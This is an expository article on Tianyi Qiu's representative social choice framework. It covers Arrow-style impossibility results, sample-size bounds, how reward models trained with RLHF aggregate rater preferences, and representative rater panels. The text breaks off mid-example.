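# Tianyi Qiu's representative social choice framework for AI alignment

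## The problem and the model: collective decisions from a sample of opinions

Representative social choice is a mathematical framework for studying collective decisions based on a small sample of people's opinions. A jury decides a case on behalf of a population. A legislature writes laws on many questions, most of which its members never discussed with most of their voters. A company that trains a language model has some people judge some of the model's replies, and the model then answers everyone. In each case, there are too many people and too many questions to ask everyone about everything. Tianyi Qiu (2024) treats these cases as one problem in *Representative Social Choice*, and uses statistical learning theory, the mathematics of drawing general conclusions from finite data, to study how well such decisions serve the population behind the sample.

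Qiu wrote the paper as an intern at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, and posted it on the preprint server arXiv in October 2024. That November, CHAI reported in its notice *Representative Social Choice* (2024) that the paper had been accepted by the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop at NeurIPS 2024, a large machine learning conference. The workshop poster had an earlier title, *Towards Representative Social Choice Using Statistical Learning Theory*. The paper won the workshop's Best Paper Award, according to the Foresight Institute's profile *Tianyi Alex Qiu*. Qiu revised it in October 2025, and arXiv lists it as in press at the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*.

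### Social choice theory and Arrow's theorem

Social choice theory is the study of rules that combine many people's preferences into one collective preference. Arrow (1950), in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, first stated the theorem that founded the field. Suppose that each voter ranks three or more options and that a rule has to turn these rankings into a single collective one. Kenneth Arrow, an economist, set four conditions for such a rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* summarises roughly as follows:

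- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for any coherent rankings the voters might have.
- Pareto efficiency: if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single voter whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

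Arrow proved that no rule meets all four.

IIA is the least obvious of the conditions, and a points system can break it. In one such system, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. If three voters rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A, B leads A by seven points to six. If the two minority voters then move C to last place, ranking B over A over C, A rises to eight points and overtakes B, although no voter has changed how they rank A against B.

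Comparing the options two at a time by majority vote avoids this problem but has another. If one voter ranks A over B over C, a second B over C over A, and a third C over A over B, then majorities of two to one prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. These preferences form a cycle, so no ranking can agree with all three. With only two options, neither problem can arise, and ordinary majority vote is satisfactory. Qiu therefore handles yes/no questions separately from questions with three or more possible outcomes. When there are three or more outcomes, Qiu proves two impossibility theorems like Arrow's: in the cases they cover, no decision rule can meet a set of fairness conditions modelled on Arrow's.

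Qiu objects to two assumptions in existing models of social choice. The first is that a group decides a single issue or several unrelated ones. In real elections, candidates offer packages of policies, so a voter who likes a candidate's tax plan also has to accept that candidate's foreign policy. The second assumption is that the decision rule takes everyone's preferences on every issue as input. Qiu argues that these assumptions leave out the reason representation exists, which is that people delegate decisions when there are too many issues and too many people to consult.

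The first complaint is a little too broad as a description of the whole field, because judgment aggregation, a branch of social choice theory that Qiu cites, already deals with votes on logically connected propositions. Qiu's contribution is to combine linked issues with a random sample of opinions. Qiu describes the results on sample size, and the first and simpler of the two impossibility theorems, as mainly conceptual work using methods well known in other fields, and claims new mathematics only for the tools behind the second theorem.

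### Where AI alignment comes in

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. A common method for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers show a person two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better. They collect many of these comparisons and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how much people will like a reply. They then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its replies higher.

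Qiu treats RLHF as a case of representative social choice. Each comparison is one person's opinion on one question with two possible outcomes. The set of comparisons is the sample, and the trained model's behaviour is the collective decision. RLHF fits this description only in part, but closely enough to make the framework's definitions easier to follow.

The other applications fit the model to varying degrees. A randomly selected jury fits closely. Shareholders elect a board of directors and voters elect a legislature, so treating the members as a random sample of the people they represent is a larger idealisation. The model also leaves out discussion. Jurors argue and change their minds, whereas a sampled opinion in Qiu's framework stays fixed once collected.

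### The parts of the model

The framework starts with a set of *issues*, which are questions to be decided. Each issue has the same number N of possible outcomes. Qiu's example is which construction project a province should launch this year. The set may be infinite, which suits language models because there is no obvious limit to the prompts people can write.

An *ordering* ranks the outcomes of one issue from best to worst, without ties. A yes/no issue has two orderings, yes above no and no above yes. An issue with three outcomes has six. A *profile* is a list of orderings, one for each issue. Each person in the population has a profile, and the collective decision is also a profile.

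An invented example will serve for the rest of the definitions. Suppose that a developer has to settle three yes/no issues about an AI assistant:

1. Should it give drug dosages to users who are nurses? 70% of people say yes.
2. Should it give drug dosages to users who are not? 40% say yes.
3. Should it swear when the user swears? 55% say yes.

There are eight possible profiles, from yes-yes-yes to no-no-no.

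The *saliency distribution* gives every issue a positive weight, and the weights add up to one. In the example, each issue has a weight of one third. An issue's weight represents both its importance and its probability of being drawn into the sample, so an issue that matters twice as much is drawn twice as often. This is mathematically convenient because the plain average over a sample already reflects importance. But using the same weight for both is a strong assumption, since the prompts that a developer happens to collect opinions on may not be the ones that matter most.

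Qiu represents the *population* as a probability distribution over profiles, which gives the chance that a randomly chosen person has any particular combination of views. For most purposes, it is enough to know, for each issue separately, what share of people hold each ordering. The three percentages in the example are these shares.

The *sample* is a finite collection of opinions, each one person's ordering on one issue. Each opinion comes from drawing an issue at random according to the saliency weights, then drawing a random person's ordering on that issue. The sample records the issue and the ordering but not the person's identity. Nobody in the model can therefore have a special say, so Arrow's non-dictatorship condition holds automatically.

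### The candidate space

The *candidate space* is the set of profiles that the decision rule is allowed to output. In the example, suppose the assistant cannot tell which users are nurses. It must then give dosages to everyone or to no one, so issues 1 and 2 must get the same answer. Four of the eight profiles remain: yes-yes-yes, yes-yes-no, no-no-yes and no-no-no.

The candidate space does most to distinguish this model from Arrow's setting, where every collective ranking is available. For a legislature, it consists of the profiles that some set of laws could bring about, and for a language model, those that some trained version of the model could realise. The profiles a language model could realise are far fewer than all conceivable ones. A hundred yes/no issues allow about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations of answers, but a language model produces all its answers from one set of parameters,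 and training that changes its answer to one question tends to change its answers to similar questions too. Qiu adds that models acquire tendencies in pretraining that limit what later alignment training can achieve. These limits are blurred, since some combinations of answers are merely hard to train into a model. Qiu acknowledges that such tendencies are often probabilistic, and treats the sharp boundary as a useful approximation.

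Links between issues make even mild fairness conditions harder to state. Suppose everyone wanted nurses to get dosages and other users not to get them. Because the issues are linked, the assistant would have to go against a unanimous population on one of them, whatever decision rule it used. Qiu therefore restates Pareto efficiency so that it applies only when two allowed profiles differ on a single issue. If the population is unanimous on that issue, then with a large enough sample the rule should almost never choose the profile that goes against everyone.

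A *mechanism*, finally, is a rule that turns any sample into a profile from the candidate space.

### Population utility and sample utility

To compare profiles, Qiu needs a measure of how well each one serves the population. For yes/no issues this is the *population utility*, the average share of people who agree with the profile, weighted by saliency. In symbols,

U(C) = Σ<sub>i</sub> w(i) × a(i, C)

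where C is the profile, w(i) is the weight of issue i, and a(i, C) is the share of people who agree with C on issue i. Without any constraint, the best profile simply follows the majority on each issue. In the example that is yes-no-yes, which scores (0.70 + 0.60 + 0.55) / 3, or 0.617. The assistant cannot carry it out, however, because it would have to recognise nurses.

| Profile | Agree on issue 1 | Agree on issue 2 | Agree on issue 3 | Population utility | Allowed? |
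|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes-no-yes | 70% | 60% | 55% | 0.617 | no |
| yes-yes-yes | 70% | 40% | 55% | 0.550 | yes |
| yes-yes-no | 70% | 40% | 45% | 0.517 | yes |
| no-no-yes | 30% | 60% | 55% | 0.483 | yes |
| no-no-no | 30% | 60% | 45% | 0.450 | yes |

The best allowed profile is yes-yes-yes, so everyone gets dosages even though 60% of people oppose giving them to users who are not nurses. The larger majority on issue 1 outweighs the smaller one on issue 2. But if issue 2 had more than twice the weight of issue 1, refusing everyone would score higher.

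Population utility doesn't account for how strongly people hold their opinions or how disagreement is spread across people, though both might matter. For example, two different populations could match the percentages above. In the first, 40% want dosages for everyone, 30% want them for nurses only, and 30% want them for no one. If the assistant gives dosages to everyone, that last 30% lose on both of the linked issues. In the second, 10% want dosages for everyone, 60% for nurses only, and 30% only for people who are not nurses, so nobody loses on both issues if the assistant gives dosages to everyone. The utility of yes-yes-yes is 0.55 in either case.

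With three or more outcomes, two orderings can partly agree, so Qiu uses a *scoring rule* instead of the share of people who agree. This function assigns a number to each pair of orderings, one from a person and one from the profile. For instance, the score could be the fraction of outcome pairs that both orderings rank the same way. The orderings A over B over C and A over C over B agree on two of the three pairs, so their score would be two thirds.

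Someone with only a sample can calculate the *sample utility*, the fraction of the collected opinions that agree with a given profile, but not the population utility. Qiu's *majority vote* mechanism picks the allowed profile with the highest sample utility. When there are three or more outcomes, a *scoring mechanism* picks the allowed profile with the highest average score instead. Because majority vote chooses between whole profiles, it can go against the majority on a particular issue, as it would in the example even if the developer had asked everyone.

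It can also go wrong through bad luck. Suppose the developer collects twelve opinions. Four are about issue 1 (three yes, one no), five about issue 2 (one yes, four no) and three about issue 3 (two yes, one no). Six of the twelve agree with yes-yes-yes, for a sample utility of 0.5. Seven agree with no-no-yes, for a sample utility of 0.583, so majority vote selects no-no-yes. But the utility of no-no-yes in the population is only 0.483. The developer has chosen the worse profile and, because of the sample, overestimated how many people will agree with it.

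## How many sampled opinions are enough

The developer who chose a profile from twelve opinions made an error that statisticians call *overfitting*, which means picking something because it matches the accidents of a sample. If someone names a profile before seeing the sample, its sample utility is an unbiased estimate of its population utility. But the sample utility of the highest-scoring profile tends to be too high, because that profile was selected partly by luck. Suppose 1,000 people each toss a fair coin 100 times. Most get about 50 heads, but the luckiest will typically get about 66, and that person can still expect about 50 heads in the next 100 tosses. Similarly, if a candidate space holds 1,000 very different profiles, each with a population utility of 0.5, one of them may well agree with 66 of 100 sampled opinions.

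A guarantee about the chosen profile has to cover every profile the mechanism might have chosen. The sample must be large enough to estimate the utilities of all these profiles accurately at once, which takes more opinions when the candidate space is more varied.

### VC dimension and Theorem 1

Qiu measures the variety of a candidate space by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a standard measure from learning theory, rather than by counting profiles, because the space can be infinite. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of yes/no issues on which the candidate space contains every combination of answers.

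In the AI assistant example, the four allowed profiles are yes-yes-yes, yes-yes-no, no-no-yes and no-no-no. All four combinations of answers to issues 1 and 3 (dosages for nurses, and swearing) occur, so the VC dimension is at least 2. It is exactly 2, because a VC dimension of 3 would require all eight combinations of answers to the three issues. If the assistant could recognise nurses, all eight profiles would be available and the VC dimension would be 3.

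The VC dimension can stay small even with infinitely many issues. Suppose a developer sets a risk threshold, and an assistant answers every request up to that threshold and refuses the rest. Depending on the threshold, the assistant could answer or refuse any single request. But no threshold makes it answer the riskier of two requests and refuse the safer one, so the VC dimension is 1.

Theorem 1 applies this measure to yes/no issues. Let d be the VC dimension, ε the error that the developer will tolerate, and δ the acceptable probability of failure. If the number of sampled opinions n satisfies

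n ≥ (c/ε²) × d × (log d + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sample utility of every allowed profile is within ε of its population utility. Here c is a constant that Qiu leaves unspecified. The size of the population does not appear in the formula, so a large country needs no bigger a sample than a small town. Accuracy is expensive, though: halving ε slightly more than quadruples the requirement.

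With a sample of this size, majority vote chooses a profile whose population utility is within 2ε of the best available (Corollary 5.2). The gap can reach 2ε because the sample estimate may be ε too high for the chosen profile and ε too low for the best one.

### Turning disagreement into a learning problem

The standard VC dimension theorem concerns questions with correct answers, such as whether a photograph shows a cat. A question that splits a population 70 to 30 has no single correct answer, so Qiu has to convert the problem before applying the theorem.

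The proof splits each issue into a "yes" copy, where yes is correct, and a "no" copy, where no is correct. It divides the issue's weight between them in proportion to the share of people who give each answer. In the example, issue 1 has a weight of one third and 70% of people say yes, so its yes copy gets a weight of 0.233 and its no copy gets 0.1. A profile has the same answer for both copies, so a profile with yes on issue 1 is right on the yes copy and wrong on the no copy. A profile's population utility is exactly the total weight of the copies it gets right.

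A sampled "yes" on issue 1 likewise becomes a draw of the yes copy, which leaves sample utility unchanged. The VC dimension also stays the same. A profile always assigns the same answer to both copies of an issue, so no set containing both can show every combination of answers. Disagreement between people is now variation in which copy is drawn, so the standard theorem applies.

### Some actual numbers

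Since Theorem 1 has an unspecified constant, it does not by itself yield a sample size. For a finite candidate space, there is a simpler bound with no unknown constants, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives in two steps. For one fixed profile, the probability that sample and population utility differ by more than ε is at most 2e<sup>−2nε²</sup>, a result known as Hoeffding's inequality. With |C| profiles, the probability that at least one of them is that far off is at most |C| times as large. Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives

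n ≥ ln(2|C|/δ) / (2ε²)

The table shows the result for δ = 0.05, a 5% risk of failure.

| Candidate space | Number of profiles | Opinions needed, ε = 0.05 | Opinions needed, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One profile, fixed in advance | 1 | 738 | 18,445 |
| The assistant example | 4 | 1,016 | 25,376 |
| A thousand profiles | 1,000 | 2,120 | 52,984 |
| A million profiles | 1,000,000 | 3,501 | 87,522 |
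| 100 yes/no issues with no links | about 10<sup>30</sup> | 14,601 | 365,018 |

The number of sampled opinions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate profiles, so going from a thousand profiles to a million adds fewer than 1,400 opinions at ε = 0.05.

But an error of 0.05 may be too large to be useful. The allowed profiles in the assistant example have utilities between 0.45 and 0.55, so a guarantee of coming within 2ε = 0.1 of the best excludes none of them. To be sure of choosing yes-yes-yes over the runner-up, which is 0.033 behind, the developer needs an ε of about 0.017 and so about 9,100 opinions. This number is cautious because the bound has to hold for every possible population. For the percentages in the example, a direct calculation shows that about 1,000 opinions would give majority vote a 95% chance of finding the best profile. But the developer can't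 do that calculation beforehand, because it requires the percentages that the sample is meant to estimate.

The guarantee also applies to an average over issues. If an issue has a weight of one in a thousand, a sample of 2,120 opinions will contain about two on it. Majority vote can get that issue badly wrong while the overall error stays well under 0.05.

### Issues with three or more outcomes

For the scoring mechanisms that Qiu uses when issues have more than two outcomes, Theorem 2 gives the corresponding guarantee that the chosen profile's average score in the population is within 2ε of the best available. Scores are numbers, not simply right or wrong, so the VC dimension no longer applies directly. Theorem 2 instead uses *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well the candidate space can fit pure noise. Each sampled opinion is given a random plus or minus sign, and the measure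 is based on how closely the best-matching profile's scores fit those signs. If some profile usually matches them well, the candidate space is flexible enough to overfit. Theorem 2 requires this complexity to be at most ε/c and the sample size to be at least (c/ε²) log(1/δ).

Corollary 6.2 turns this into a sample size for a finite number of issues, |I|, with N outcomes each:

n ≥ (c/ε²) × (|I| N log N + log(1/δ))

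The term |I| N log N comes from counting profiles. Each issue has N! possible orderings, so there are at most (N!)<sup>|I|</sup> profiles, and the logarithm of N! is at most N log N. With 100 unlinked three-outcome issues and scores between 0 and 1, there are 6<sup>100</sup> profiles, and the finite bound gives about 36,600 opinions at ε = δ = 0.05. The number of opinions required grows roughly in proportion to the number of issues. Links between issues reduce the number of allowed profiles, and Qiu notes that Theorem 2 can then give a smaller figure.

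### Sharper bounds, and where they stop helping

Learning theory offers tighter bounds than Theorem 1. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*, recount how earlier work reduced the worst-case sample size for yes/no problems to the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε², which no general bound can improve on except in its constant. Theorem 1 instead multiplies the VC dimension d by three logarithms, which makes its expression about 13 times as large when d = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.05, constants aside. Alon and colleagues extend the sharper rate to functions with numerical values, which scoring mechanisms use. Replacing Qiu's bounds with these would reduce the required sample sizes without changing the framework's conclusions.

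Sharper formulas help little with language models because the candidate space is so large. *On sample complexity of neural networks* (2019) gives a bound for a broad class of networks that depends on the number of weights. For a billion weights and ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is about 22 quadrillion opinions. A cruder count gives a lower figure. A billion 16-bit parameters have 2<sup>16,000,000,000</sup> possible settings, for which the finite bound requires about 2.2 trillion opinions. Preference datasets often contain tens or hundreds of thousands of opinions.

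Networks trained on such datasets can still generalise well. The bounds are so high because they cover every network that the parameters could encode, whereas alignment training starts from one pretrained model and usually stays close to it. The candidate space that matters in practice is probably much smaller, but Qiu does not estimate its VC dimension. Theorem 1 therefore shows which quantities matter for a language model, but not how many comparisons a developer should collect.

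### Repeated raters

These figures all assume that each opinion is an independent random draw from the population. But in RLHF, each rater often judges many pairs of replies. Someone who likes cautious answers will tend to prefer them across prompts, so their thousandth label adds less information than a new rater's first.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*. If each person gives m labels, and ρ is the correlation between two labels from the same person, the design effect is

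1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the total number of labels by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies the formula to groups of raters who share working conditions. It also works for labels from one person.

Suppose 40 people give 1,000 labels each and ρ is 0.05. The design effect is 50.95, so the 40,000 labels are worth about 785 independent ones. By the finite bound at ε = 0.05, that is roughly enough to evaluate one profile fixed in advance, but choosing between two takes 877. More labels from the same people would hardly help. A formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) implies that one person's labels can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent ones, here 20 per person, or 800 in total. Spreading the same 40,000 labels over more people helps far more. They would be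 worth about 6,700 if 400 people gave 100 each, and about 27,600 if 4,000 people gave ten each.

The value of 0.05 is only illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters. Many developers could not calculate it from their own data either, because preference datasets typically don't retain rater identifiers (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026, *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*).

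*Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), a small study, shows how serious the problem can become. Three Bangla speakers rated how well emojis chosen by eight language models captured the emotion of 290 sentences. Each person rated every model on every sentence, giving 6,960 ratings. A conventional analysis found significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of models, but none remained significant when Sadab and Sakhawat treated the three raters as a sample from a larger population. Removing one rater changed the winning model in two of the three possible cases. They calculated that reaching a conventional standard of reliability with those sentences would take 27 raters, and that with only three raters no number of sentences would be enough. Their raters agreed unusually little, so the problem should be less severe on more clear-cut questions.

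### Unrepresentative raters

Repeated labels make a sample less informative than its size suggests. Sampling from an unrepresentative pool is worse, because a larger sample then gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. If the shares of people who hold each view differ between the rater pool and the population by β, on average across issues, Qiu's argument guarantees only that majority vote comes within 2(ε + β) of the best profile. More opinions from the same pool can reduce ε but not β. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that developers differ strikingly in choices such as how to select raters, and that their technical reports often give only partial reasons or none.

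One remedy is *sortition*, in which organisers of citizens' assemblies draw a panel by lottery from a pool of volunteers, using quotas to make the panel resemble the population. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) applied this to language models in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. They used PRISM, a public dataset that pairs people's ratings of chatbot replies with information about the raters. From its 1,394 raters they drew a panel of 145 that matched US adults on seven characteristics, including age, education and religion. They then trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on different parts of the data.

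The standard for judging the models was a "constitution" of 75 principles for AI behaviour that about 1,000 broadly representative US adults had written and voted on in an earlier project. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the five models' answers by how well they followed that principle. In the table, a model gets four points for each first place and none for each last place.

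| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Average points, 1B | Average points, 3B | Average points, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quota panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.33 | 2.39 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own US-representative subset | 230 | 9,541 | 2.17 | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| All raters, weighted by their chance of joining a panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.93 |
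| No preference training | – | – | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.49 |

At 8 billion parameters, the panel-trained model beat the one trained on everyone's unweighted data in 61.8% of comparisons, and the model trained on weighted data beat it in 52.0%. Sana and colleagues conclude that representative panels bring models closer to the public's values, and that the benefit grows with model size. The benefit clearly grows in some comparisons, but the quota panel's lead over the unweighted data rose from 0.49 points to 0.56 and then fell to 0.53.

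The results fit the idea that the choice of people can matter more than the number of labels, since the panel supplied only a tenth of the data. But the models also ranked by dataset size, with those trained on the smallest datasets performing best. Every model received the same number of training updates, so training went through the panel's comparisons about 20 times and the full dataset only twice. Sana and colleagues shortened the training for the two smaller datasets and got the same order, with slightly smaller gaps. That check equalised how far the models' parameters moved, but the panel's data was still repeated far more. An equally small panel chosen without quotas would have separated the two explanations, but none of the five models used one. The weighted scheme has the same average objective as the panel, yet it gained much less. This suggests that something besides demographic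 balance helped the panel, perhaps luck, since it was drawn only once.

The test has other limits. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were based in the United States, so most of the panel matched Americans demographically but lived elsewhere. All the models were from one family, and the only judge was another language model, GPT-5.2. It ranked each set of answers five times, but repeated ratings by one model are highly correlated. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings by the same model were worth between one and two independent ones on one benchmark. Sana and colleagues treat the repeated rankings as independent when calculating margins of error for the average points, so those margins are probably too narrow.

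A panel that meets its demographic quotas may still not share the population's opinions. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, surveyed 1,151 people in the UK, repeatedly drew panels of 40 from them, and measured how far each panel's levels of concern about climate change differed from those of the whole group. Panels drawn at random had an average error of 0.0939, meaning that about 9% of the members would have to be replaced by people with different levels of concern for a perfect match. With quotas on seven demographic characteristics, the error was 0.0945. Adding quotas for party support reduced it only to 0.0910, even though party and climate concern were moderately related. Quotas on climate concern itself reduced it to 0.0353.

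This finding doesn't directly contradict the sortition experiment. Kalayci and colleagues compared their panels with the group they had drawn them from, so the quotas had no skew to correct. In PRISM, the pool differed from the US population, and quotas could remove some of that difference, but only to the extent that demographics predict opinions. For climate concern, the seven characteristics predicted too little to help.

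Finer quotas might capture more. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) points out that quotas on separate characteristics do not directly control combinations of them, so a panel can have the right number of women and the right number of graduates but too few women who are graduates. *Does Representation Guarantee Welfare?* (de Raaij, Procaccia and Psomas, 2025) shows that representing combinations of two or more characteristics guarantees better collective decisions in general, and finds from real data that representing pairs is feasible. Quotas on opinions themselves suit an assembly with a single topic, but a language model answers questions on every topic, and a developer who added a quota for each would soon be unable to form a panel that satisfied them all. With quotas on only seven characteristics, the largest panel that Sana and colleagues could form from almost 1,400 people had 145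 members.

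## What the framework says about RLHF and pluralistic alignment

Qiu maps RLHF onto the framework by treating comparisons as the sample and a model's achievable behaviours as the candidate space, but doesn't specify what counts as an issue. Qiu describes raters' comparisons as yes/no issues, but also uses language models to illustrate the ideas behind the second impossibility theorem, which concerns issues with three or more outcomes. How an issue is defined determines which of the framework's results apply to RLHF.

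### An issue as one pair of replies

If an issue consists of a prompt and two replies, and the question is which reply is better, a rater's comparison gives a complete ordering of the issue's outcomes, as the model requires. If the raters are also independent and representative, Theorem 1 applies, and its guarantee covers whichever allowed profile RLHF training produces.

Older theories of voting have no counterpart to this guarantee. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, singles out generalisation as something classical social choice misses. A reward model has to extend what it learned to new replies, new prompts and new people. Qiu's framework, which appeared 20 months before the survey, handles all three together, because each draw picks a prompt, a pair of replies and a person. The guarantee assumes that future cases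 come from the same distribution as the sample. That assumption holds less well in RLHF, because the trained model writes different replies from the ones raters compared.

The impossibility theorems need at least three outcomes, so they don't apply to single pairs. But majority cycles can still be a problem, because the candidate space excludes some combinations of answers. Comparing three replies u, v and w to the same prompt in pairs gives three yes/no issues. A reward model gives each reply one score, so it cannot place u above v, v above w and w above u, or the reverse. That leaves six of the eight combinations of answers. If majorities form a cycle, no reward model can follow all three of them, just as the assistant that couldn't recognise nurses couldn't follow the majority on both dosage questions.

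How often this happens depends on how finely the reward model distinguishes replies. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split a reward model's avoidable prediction error into two parts. One comes from treating different replies as identical, and the other from cycles that no set of scores can fit. In tests on ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, finer representations reduced the first part and increased the second, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. This is weak evidence for keeping the candidate space small, because if a finer representation preserves every distinction in a coarser one, a reward model can always reproduce the coarser scores, so its lowest achievable error cannot rise. The increase in total error beyond the intermediate level probably reflects how they fitted the models.

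### An issue as a prompt with many replies

The impossibility theorems can apply if an issue is instead a prompt whose outcomes are many possible replies. But Qiu's sample contains full orderings, whereas RLHF raters usually compare two replies. Halpern and colleagues note that developers often split even longer rankings into pairs.

Pairwise comparisons carry less information than full rankings. Suppose half of one population ranks three replies u over v over w, and the other half ranks them w over v over u. In a second population, all six possible rankings are equally common. Both populations split 50–50 on every pair, yet v is the first choice of nobody in the first population and of a third of people in the second.

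The theorems still apply when a mechanism receives only one pairwise comparison from each full ordering. A mechanism that receives full orderings could ignore everything except one pair from each, so if no mechanism can satisfy the fairness conditions with full orderings, none can with pairs.

Other differences between the framework and RLHF matter more. Qiu fixes the number of outcomes, while a language model can produce practically unlimited replies. Qiu's fairness conditions also describe what happens as opinions on an issue accumulate, but a preference dataset may contain only one comparison per prompt. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, add that the model can change while developers are collecting data. They consider Arrow-style theorems suggestive for RLHF but not decisive, which seems right.

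### Do language models have privileged orderings?

The second impossibility theorem applies only if the candidate space leaves enough freedom on some issue, which Qiu expresses through privileged orderings. An ordering of some outcomes is privileged if an allowed profile stays allowed when that ordering replaces any other ordering of the same outcomes and nothing else changes. The theorem requires a cycle of privileged orderings among at least three outcomes, such as u above v, v above w and w above u.

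Qiu suggests that tendencies from pretraining, such as treating similar cases alike or falling back on a default, give language models privileged orderings. Qiu offers this as an abstraction and does not measure whether any model has such an ordering.

Even if a model usually refuses risky medical questions, "refuse above answer" may not be privileged on any one of them. For it to be privileged on a question, every achievable version of the model that prefers to answer that question must have a counterpart that prefers to refuse it and behaves identically everywhere else. Training a model to refuse one question tends to make it refuse similar ones, which is evidence that some versions have no such counterpart, although a large model may be able to memorise isolated exceptions. Researchers could test this by retraining a model on a single prompt and measuring what else changes.

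A default would not be enough for the theorem to apply either. If placing refusal above any other outcome is privileged, but placing another outcome above refusal is not, no cycle of privileged orderings can include refusal. The theorem better fits a model that can rank the replies to a prompt in any order without side effects. Pretrained tendencies that limit this freedom could even make the fairness conditions achievable, though Qiu proves only that for each pattern of privileged orderings without such cycles, there is some candidate space where the conditions can be met.

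### Why RLHF is not majority vote

Theorem 1 covers whatever profile training selects, but it doesn't imply that the profile is a good one. The guarantee of coming close to the best available profile belongs to Qiu's majority vote mechanism, which maximises agreement with the sample. Standard RLHF optimises something else, and a population from one of Qiu's proofs shows the difference:

- 2/9 of people rank u over v over w.
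- 4/9 rank w over u over v.
- 3/9 rank v over w over u.

The majorities form a cycle, since 6/9 prefer u to v, 5/9 prefer v to w, and 7/9 prefer w to u. Suppose that the three pairs are equally important yes/no issues and that a reward model can produce any of the six rankings. With a large enough sample, majority vote then almost always chooses the ranking with the most pairwise agreement, as a voting method called the Kemeny rule does. That ranking is w, u, v. 7/9 of people agree with it on w over u, 6/9 on u over v, and 4/9 on w over v, for an average of 17/27, or 0.630. The runner-up, v, w, u, averages 15/27.

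Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts the share of people who prefer reply x to reply y from the difference between their scores:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r(x) − r(y))</sup>)

Training fits the scores to make the observed comparisons as probable as possible. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) point out in *Differential Voting* that, with only one pair of replies, the one most people prefer gets the higher score. With several replies, the scores have to fit all the pairs together. Halpern and colleagues show that in the ideal case, where the developer has unlimited data and each reply can receive any score, the best-fitting scores correctly predict each reply's average share of wins against the others. Replies are therefore ranked by how often people prefer them to a randomly chosen alternative.

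This is the Borda rule, the same points system that violated IIA in the example with options A, B and C. The average points are:

- w: (4/9 × 2) + (3/9 × 1) = 11/9
- u: (2/9 × 2) + (4/9 × 1) = 8/9
- v: (3/9 × 2) + (2/9 × 1) = 8/9

The reward model gives u and v equal scores, with w ahead of both by about 0.45. Its predictions are wrong for every pair:

| Comparison | People who agree | Reward model's prediction |
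|---|---|---|
| u over v | 67% | 50% |
| v over w | 56% | 39% |
| w over u | 78% | 61% |

In any real sample, chance breaks the tie between u and v. Each order is about equally likely however large the sample, even though two thirds of people prefer u. This violates convergence, Qiu's condition that a large enough sample should almost always give the same ranking of two outcomes unless the population is evenly split on them. About half the time, training produces w, v, u, whose average agreement is 14/27, or 0.519. This is 0.111 below that of the best ranking, and more data does not reduce the gap.

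Exact ties are unusual, but the two rules can also disagree without one. If the three groups made up 20%, 44% and 36% of the population, v would have a higher Borda score than u. Training would then reliably rank v above u, although 64% of people prefer u to v. The Kemeny rule would still choose the ranking w, u, v.

The Kemeny rule violates IIA. In Qiu's population it ranks w above v, but if everyone moved u to last place, it would rank v above w, even though nobody had changed how they compare those two.

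Real training also differs from the ideal in other ways. Some developers replace the raters' split opinions on each pair with the majority's answer before they train the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the rule to Copeland's, which counts how many majority contests each reply wins. In this example each reply wins one, so all three tie. Reward models also compute every score from shared parameters, and Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can make them rank a reply below one that everyone likes less. That ranking would violate Qiu's version of Pareto efficiency only if the candidate space contained a profile that corrected the order of that pair and changed nothing else.

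### Serving people who disagree

Pluralistic alignment aims to build AI systems that serve people with different values, instead of combining those values into one standard. Qiu's framework uses a narrower idea of representation, which is how accurately a decision reflects the population's average opinion.

Suppose 60% of people answer yes on every issue, 40% answer no on every issue, and every profile is allowed. Majority vote chooses yes on every issue, so the 60% get everything they want and the 40% get nothing. The population utility is 0.6, the highest possible. Arrow's non-dictatorship condition doesn't help the minority, since it only stops a single person from dictating the result.

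A mechanism in the framework couldn't reliably share out decisions more evenly even if its designer wanted it to. Consider two populations deciding two equally important yes/no issues:

- In the first, half the people want yes-yes and half want no-no.
- In the second, half want yes-no and half want no-yes.

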